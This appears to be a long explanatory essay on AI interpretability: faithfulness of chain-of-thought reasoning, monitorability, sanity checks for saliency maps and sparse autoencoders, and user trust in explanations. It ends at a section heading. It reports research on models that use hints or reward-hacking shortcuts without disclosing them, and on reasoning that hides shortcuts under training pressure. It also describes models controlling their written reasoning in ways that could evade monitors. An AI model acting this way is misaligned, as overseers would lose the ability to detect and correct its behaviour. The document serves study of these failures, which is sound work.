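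Anyone who can edit the text can check whether a step matters. They can change 68 to 78, let the model carry on, and see whether it answers 418. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same without half the reasoning, the model didn't need that half. The model was using a step if a mistake planted there carries through to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also plants errors, to see whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so nobody can certify a model as faithful once and for all.

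The network produces its answer from both the question and the written reasoning. Something in the question can therefore influence the answer directly, without appearing in any of the written steps, so the steps can all be true and useful and still omit the decisive fact. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls it naive to imagine that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

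Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

The text on a user's screen may not be the model's raw reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw text and showed users a summary written by a model. Anthropic and Google have since done the same with many of their models. Companies understandably don't want competitors to train models on the raw text, but a summary can leave out a crucial sentence. The experiments below mostly used raw reasoning, so a user who sees only a summary has weaker evidence than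 the researchers had.

A model's final answer may leave out even more than its written reasoning does. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that a model's thinking drafts may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers need to know what the influence was, which they can ensure by supplying it themselves.

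Researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C from another answer, because the hint probably caused the switch. Finally, they read the reasoning in those cases and count how often the model mentions relying on the hint.

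Suppose researchers ask 100 questions and the hint changes 40 of the answers. The reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, so the model's disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change those answers and there was no effect to disclose.

A careful experiment also has to correct for changes the hint didn't cause, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. If 4 of the 40 would have switched to C anyway, the hint caused only 36 changes, and the rate is nearer 10/36, or 28 per cent.

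*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, introduced the method. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then tended to choose A for the new question too, and gave reasons other than the pattern. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. Without the pattern, a model correctly explained that Rooney plays football and that the eighteen is the 18-yard box. When the examples all had the answer A, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf, and answered that the sentence was implausible. Biases like this cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

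Those models lacked the training that produces modern reasoning models, so in 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with models that had received it. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message implying that somebody had obtained the answer without permission. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives their result as less than 20 per cent, which is true of many individual combinations of model and hint but not of these averages. Which model mentioned the hint more often also depended on the kind of hint. For the answer obtained without permission, Claude's rate was 41 per cent and R1's was 19 per cent.

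Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Some of the reasoning that left it out contained elaborate arguments for wrong answers.

The researchers also tried to raise this rate by training a model on difficult problems for which written reasoning was useful. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that gave a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time. According to a LessWrong summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in most cases the models almost never wrote that they were doing so.

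Planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if it gives a different, plausible argument each time, those arguments probably didn't produce its answers. The rate of such unfaithful answers was 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The two reasoning models gave such answers far less often than they failed to mention a hint, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can answer a pair of questions consistently and still leave out what influenced both answers.

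Readers can use the hint experiments to judge how much a model's silence about an influence reveals. Suppose a manager asks a model which of two suppliers to choose and mentions that she prefers the first. The model recommends the first without referring to her preference. If her remark swayed the model, the chance of silence is about 0.75, using Claude's average. If it didn't, the chance is close to 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of an uninfluenced answer is therefore 1/0.75, or about 1.3. If she started at even odds, the probability she gives to her remark having made no difference should rise only slightly, from 50 to 57 per cent.

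A model's admission that it is following a person's preference is much stronger evidence than its silence. If a model writes this in 25 per cent of the cases where it is true and 2 per cent of the cases where it is false, the admission is more than twelve times as likely when the preference influenced the model as when it didn't. The 2 per cent is invented, but a model would have to make false admissions fairly often before an admission became as uninformative as silence.

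### Google's accidental penalty

Nobody had tried to change what the models wrote about hints in the hint experiments. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when training accidentally put pressure on the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a model a high score. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, such as writing code that prints the expected test results instead of calculating them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

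Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reprinted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes how the model's reasoning and solutions changed over the course of training. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

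The change is clearer in counts than in percentages. Suppose a batch of work contained 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. Hacking words fell much more, by 61 per cent, perhaps because the model came to refer to a shortcut once where it had previously discussed it at length. Anyone judging the training by those words would have reported that the penalty was working well, even though the behaviour it was meant to prevent had become more common.

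The penalty also made clean reasoning weaker evidence of an honest solution. Suppose that a model never mentions a shortcut unless it takes one. At the start, an honest solution was about nine times (1/0.112) as likely as a shortcut to come with reasoning that mentioned no shortcut. By the end, it was less than three times (1/0.364) as likely. A reader who didn't know about the penalty would have had no reason to lower the estimate, because each text would have looked as innocent as before.

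This was a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but didn't stop it, and the reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

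Kempelen designed his drawer to look deeper than it was, but a model's reasoning can become misleading without anyone at Google, or the model itself, intending to deceive. A penalty on certain words strengthens any habit that avoids them, and a model can avoid them equally well by not taking a shortcut or by writing less about it. The result for a spectator is much the same as with the drawer, because inspection has shaped the part on show. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

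Accidents of this kind have happened at Anthropic too. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, argues that they can give a misleading picture of current models, because bad behaviour may look unintentional when the reasoning doesn't mention a motive. Later models that learn from this text could also start leaving out their motives. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it assesses their risks, which limits the damage to Anthropic's published conclusions. But an outsider can't tell from a model's reasoning whether training has shaped it. Only the developer can know that, and in these cases Anthropic found out late.

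### What a model cannot do in its head

The hint experiments may have tested written reasoning where it was least likely to be informative. Adopting a supplied answer takes almost no thought, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can do it within one forward pass, a single run of the network that produces one piece of text. The commenter expects written reasoning to be far more informative when a model needs long and difficult thinking, as it would to work out a plan to deceive its developers.

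A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, and each forward pass goes through them once, in order. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. In the same way, most people can multiply 17 by 24 in their heads but need paper for two eight-digit numbers, and the paper then contains a good part of the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, makes this argument and calls the chance to read models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

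*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it leaves out some of what affected a decision. METR considers written reasoning more like a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than a story that a model tells about itself.

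Researchers repeated Anthropic's hint experiments but made some of the hints hard to use. For example, a hint might give a sum whose answer was the position of the right letter, instead of giving the letter C. PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness* reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use the hint, it almost always wrote that it was using it. It also reports that a detector the researchers built recognised the use of a hint with high accuracy, even when the reasoning didn't mention it. A reader can sometimes spot an influence from its traces, such as an argument that suddenly settles on C for no good reason.

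One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict this. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. But the hints were as easy to use on the hard questions as on the easy ones, and a hint helps a model more when it can't solve the problem without one. METR, by contrast, made the hints themselves hard to use. A difficult task therefore doesn't make all of the reasoning trustworthy. A model may have to write out forty lines of algebra, and a remark in the question may still affect its answer without appearing in the reasoning.

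Another reply to the critics is that an omission is not a falsehood. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint experiments is incompleteness. This is fair, since every explanation leaves something out. A doctor who explains a diagnosis correctly may not mention the colleague who first suggested it. But that explanation doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis without the colleague. If the question is what decided the answer, leaving out the deciding factor is a serious fault, even if the rest is accurate.

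Developers mostly want to catch bad behaviour, and even incomplete reasoning can be very useful for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. In OpenAI's 2025 research, as Naru News reports it, a monitor caught 60 per cent of one kind of cheating on coding tasks when it saw only a model's actions, and 95 per cent when it also read the reasoning.

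Researchers call this usefulness monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI tested it more broadly in December 2025 and found that models that reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor. A model whose reasoning omits half of what influenced it is not fully faithful, but it may still be easy to catch if it writes down its plans. *Lie to Me* also cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

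METR concluded only that its experiments suggest the reasoning "might" contain enough for monitoring. Even so, the evidence refutes the view that written reasoning is mere decoration. A spectator who read notes made by the man inside the Turk would have learned a great deal, even if the notes didn't mention everything he was thinking.

### A shrinking need to write

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount is growing. AISI tests this by giving models maths problems to answer without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems estimated at about 6 minutes.

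Someone reading an earlier model's reasoning could assume that it had written down some of its work on a problem that would take a person ten minutes, but they can't assume this with Astra. Many tasks that companies now give to AI agents would take a person hours or days, so models probably still have to write down much of that work. But they can now make some fairly complicated decisions without writing anything.

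AISI also measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when asked, though they still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

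OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave something out won't necessarily do so. But it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This admission deserves some weight because it goes against OpenAI's interest, as the company has relied on such monitoring in its own safety arguments.

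In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs numbers through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. This lets the network do more of its reasoning internally, which weakens the mechanical reason for expecting hard thinking to appear in the written text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who was "extremely concerned" but didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that later models might reason almost entirely inside the network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that keeping written reasoning monitorable was a core goal of the company's research.

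Astra reportedly makes limited use of recurrent depth, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report that the technique had not caused problems for monitoring in practice. Recurrent depth may explain Astra's jump from 6 minutes to 40, but Astra is also stronger in other ways, and OpenAI's research suggests that stronger models can do more without writing anyway.

### Judging a particular piece of reasoning

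Written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful if the reader only wants to check the answer. If a model writes out a proof and every step is valid, the theorem is true, even if the network arrived at the proof in some other way. A reader can also check the multiplication of 17 by 24 without knowing how the network did it. The network's method may differ from the written one, and researchers have found a Claude model describing the schoolbook method of addition when it had used another.

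Written reasoning is much less revealing when a model makes a hiring decision. Suppose a company asks a model to rank job applicants, and the model cites experience and qualifications to explain its ranking. A name, an age or a manager's passing comment could have changed the order without the model needing to write about it, so its absence from the reasoning is very weak evidence that it played no part. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them with other details. Those details were real and relevant, so reading the explanation more carefully wouldn't have revealed the stereotyping.

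Written reasoning is most informative about an agent that works for hours on a complicated job. An agent that stole money through many dependent steps would probably have to write some of them down. A developer who reads the raw reasoning, and knows that training never penalised its content, can treat the absence of such a plan as evidence that the agent had none. A customer who reads a summary of the same work and knows nothing about the training has much weaker evidence. Neither can rule out a harmful act that takes little planning, such as copying a password into the wrong file.

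The company ranking applicants can get better evidence by deleting the manager's comment, asking the model again, and comparing the rankings. This doesn't require looking inside the model or trusting its explanation. Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the company should ask several times with and without the comment. If the order consistently changes, the comment mattered, regardless of what the model wrote about experience.

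## Pictures and labels of a network's inner parts

Deleting a manager's comment and running the model again can show that the comment changed a ranking, but not what the network did with it. To find that out, researchers turn the network's weights and activations into forms a person can understand, such as coloured pictures or short labels. These can look convincing even when they have little to do with what the network has learned. Some popular pictures hardly change when researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers, and neither do the average scores they use to judge labels.

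### How the pictures and labels are made

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind measures how much the network's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if one pixel were slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the pixel gets a value of 2. Mathematicians call this rate of change the gradient. The computer works it out for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values most strongly.

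Several methods modify this procedure. GradCAM measures the effect of a late layer's activations instead of the pixels, and produces a blurry patch instead of scattered dots. Guided backpropagation works back from the score to the pixels and sets negative values to zero on the way, which makes the picture sharper. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.

Researchers also use synthetic images to show what a single unit responds to. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel to increase the unit's activation. The resulting image shows only what activates the unit most strongly. Snouts and fur suggest that the unit detects dogs, but it may respond to quite different things in ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) demonstrates that someone can also make such images show something unrelated to how the network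 behaves.

In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to label features. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations of the first into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns a long list of fixed patterns, called features, and approximates each new set of activations as a sum:

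activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature on this occasion, which is usually zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = (error in reproducing the activations)² + λ × (sum of the z's)

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Some designs instead limit the number of active features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2, a Google language model, and allowed about 80 to 320 features to be active at a time.

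Labelling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and the model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second model then uses the description to guess which passages in a new set activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that didn't, so a useless label would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

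The score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether the network learned the feature in training or uses it.

### Scrambling the weights

A picture that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first, redrawing the heat map after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned.

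The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed much the same however many layers they scrambled. The Turk's dummy machinery would likewise have looked the same with a beginner hidden in the cabinet.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, although the network had learned nothing true about zeros. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stayed the same after that change could not have been explaining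 how the scans and the diagnoses were related.

The maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People easily mistake an outline of a bird for a good explanation because they think the network should be using the bird.

Gradient-times-input gave a mixed result, and an invented example with a four-pixel picture shows why. Suppose the network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results to get its score. The gradient for each pixel is then its weight.

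| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, learned weights | 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input, learned weights | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, random weights | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

Changing the weights changes the gradient everywhere. Gradient-times-input stays at zero wherever the picture is dark, so the bright shape in the middle remains visible whatever the weights are, and only the signs and sizes of its values change. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. The outline of a bird was still visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new values, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately, which someone looking at the picture would probably have missed.

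Whether a method passes also depends on the images. In a photograph of a bird against a plain sky, even a random network may produce a map that marks the bird, because there is little else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test. The claim that its maps don't depend on the network is therefore too broad.

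Passing the randomisation test shows only that a heat map depends on the network's weights, not that it depends on them in the right way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a newer heat-map method whose maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that coloured the pixels by an arbitrary function of the weights would also produce a different map each time.

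### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same kind of check to feature labels in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared.

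Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label them. To score a label, they marked certain words in a passage and asked the model whether the marks fitted the label. Labels for the trained and random networks got similar scores, well above those for the control.

The paper prints some randomly chosen features from the largest model. For the ten from layers 0 to 16, the average score is 0.92 with the trained network, 0.83 with a randomized network that kept only its learned representations of individual words, and 0.51 with the control. Guessing would score 0.5. Six of the ten features from the trained network score above 0.9, as do five of the ten from the randomized one. In this small sample, a score above 0.9 is only 1.2 times as likely with the trained network as with the mostly randomized one.

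The random network can get high scores because it treats each word consistently. It turns "record" into a meaningless pattern of activations, but the pattern is much the same each time, so the autoencoder can learn to detect it. A language model can then easily write a label that predicts where the feature will be active. The control gives each word a new pattern every time, so its labels are no better than guesses.

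Some labels make these simple features sound more sophisticated than they are. One feature from the random network is labeled "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", and the label goes on to mention direct human action. Most of the printed examples are the phrase "on the other hand". The label still scored 0.92, presumably because a model searching for mentions of hands will also pick out that phrase.

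Critics accepted the result but attributed part of it to the method of writing and scoring labels, a view the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* relays from several interpretability researchers. Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. In the random networks, most features respond to one word or a few, which makes them the easiest to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, and some of these still have accurate labels. One responds to the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie, and its label scores 0.90. The average score hides this difference because it counts a feature for the word "record" the same as a feature for surnames.

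Heap and colleagues first published their result under the title "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". They have since changed the title to one about the scores, and they now state that the result doesn't imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. This narrower claim fits the evidence better than the original title did.

### What a failed check proves

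If a heat map looks the same whatever the network's weights are, it will look the same for a network that relies on the bird and for one that relies on the sky behind it, so it is not evidence for either. The network may still rely on the bird, since the bird is often the part that matters, but then the map's outline of the bird is correct by luck.

A failed check on labels proves less, because the failure was in the average score. A high score doesn't show that the network learned a feature, although it may have learned many of the features that score high. Similarly, if people can pass an exam without taking the course, their results can't show that the course works, but those who took it may still have learned a lot from it.

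Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores differently. They left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder so that its features had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 for its labels, compared with 0.90 for a normal one, and did nearly as well on three other standard measures. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting autoencoders themselves.

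The "close to random" restriction was fairly loose. Each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. If the random start r is perpendicular to a useful direction f, training can still move the feature to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 with f. The feature may therefore have learned a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder could reproduce only 0.58 of the variation in the activations, down from 0.85. Learning the directions clearly helps, even though it barely changes the label scores.

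Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying. They mixed 3,200 invented features into fake activations and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover the originals. In the more realistic version, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations quite well using the wrong features. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

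A better check is whether the same features reappear each time an autoencoder is trained, because this distinguishes a trained network from a random one and label scores do not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random starting point. Roughly half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. When the researchers repeated this with a GPT-2 whose weights were random, the share of features that kept reappearing fell sharply, although labels could still score highly.

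A feature that doesn't reappear in another run may still reflect something real in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the network's activations but divided it up differently. A label on one of these features therefore describes how the autoencoder divided the region as much as anything in the network. A feature can also reappear in every run without affecting the network's answers, so researchers have to change it while the network is operating to find out whether it has an effect.

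In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a widely used set of tests for autoencoders and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people notice when a system is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants made predictions with the help of a model that used either a few pieces of information or many. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw only its output. The models otherwise behaved identically, so any difference in people's decisions had to come from what they saw.

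People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them. These results are hard to reconcile with the hope that people will catch a machine's errors if they can see inside it, especially since the workings they saw were genuine.

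Predicting an AI system's decisions and making good decisions with its help may be different abilities. Gajos and Glassman, both computer scientists at Harvard, and their colleagues compared ways of evaluating explanations in two online experiments and one in-person study. How well people could predict a system's decisions from its explanations did not predict how well they made real decisions with its help. Their reported trust and preferences were also poor guides to how well they did.

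An explanation can also raise trust without containing any information. In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed without a reason and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", almost the same as with a genuine reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that the app needed some details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group learned that the app would use those details to calculate calories and nutritional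 values, and how certain each recommendation was.

| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference in trust between the first two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people in each. The salad result is weaker, and the difference between eight and six people who felt they understood means very little. Still, most of the people who read the empty explanations felt they had understood something, though there was nothing in them to understand. All thirty participants had a background in IT.

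Real explanations did give people something to reason with. Five people in the third group turned down the salad because the app's figures showed that it was only slightly better than the alternatives. Three people in the second group turned it down because they didn't have enough information to overrule the mother. Only the third group could say how much they were giving up by rejecting the advice.

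But explanations don't always raise trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations of its individual answers. When the explanations made little sense to them, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen its results. People seem to have judged the system by how sensible its explanation looked, both when it was an empty but reasonable-sounding sentence about an algorithm and when it was a heat map that seemed mistaken because it marked a patch of sky. That is risky with a method that tends to outline the main object in a picture, because its maps will look sensible even if the network relies on something else.

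More recent studies have shown people a language model's written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in some of the reasoning and asked participants whether they had noticed any, whether they agreed with the answer and how much they trusted the model. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, and those who agreed and trusted more found fewer errors. Participants were particularly bad at noticing a missing step. These correlations don't show whether agreement made people careless, since someone who misses an error for any reason is more likely to agree with the answer. But they do show that a reader's trust is a poor sign that the reasoning is sound.

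*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for finding errors in the reasoning text that chatbots produce. It notes that popular chatbots often hide the raw reasoning, so ordinary users have no established way to inspect it.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's standard reasoning with a version that set out the steps so that a reader could check each one separately. Eighty people used one or the other to judge the model's answers to mathematical word problems. Those with the redesigned version found it more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging whether an answer was right and no more likely to correct a wrong one. The redesigned reasoning was much longer, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the redesign. Eighty people is too few to rule out a small improvement, and professionals checking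 work in their own field might have done better.

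## Experiments on a network while it runs

It is easy to trust a bad heat map or label because it looks sensible. Researchers get better evidence by intervening on the network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Willis complained that Maelzel never let anyone see the machinery moving. Intervening goes further than watching a machine run, and is like jamming one of its wheels. The results can support a causal claim, which a picture can't do. But they can also mislead, because the intervention may change the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

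### Suppressing, amplifying and swapping

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered Austin. It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

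The researchers found features that were active on text about Texas, and these were active here too. That alone was weak evidence for the two-step explanation, because a Texas feature could be active at every mention of Dallas without helping to find the capital. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found activations like this, which closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on what the model predicted.

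To find out what the features did, the researchers changed them. They suppressed some by pushing their activations below zero, and they replaced the Texas features with the California features they had found using a similar question about Oakland.

| Change | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the features for Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something other than a capital |
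| Swap Texas for California | Sacramento |

The swap is the most persuasive result because the prediction was specific. Almost any damage to a network could stop it from answering Austin, but few kinds of damage would make it answer Sacramento, the capital of California. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the swap produces Sacramento nine times in ten if the features represent the state, and that a random disturbance of the same size produces it one time in 200. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.005, or 180. The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the results.

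Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relied on those steps alone.

Interventions can also show when a feature matters, and so reveal planning that the feature's label could not. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" there and amplified "green", the ending changed, but the same intervention at any other point had no effect. They also amplified a planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

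### Golden Gate Claude

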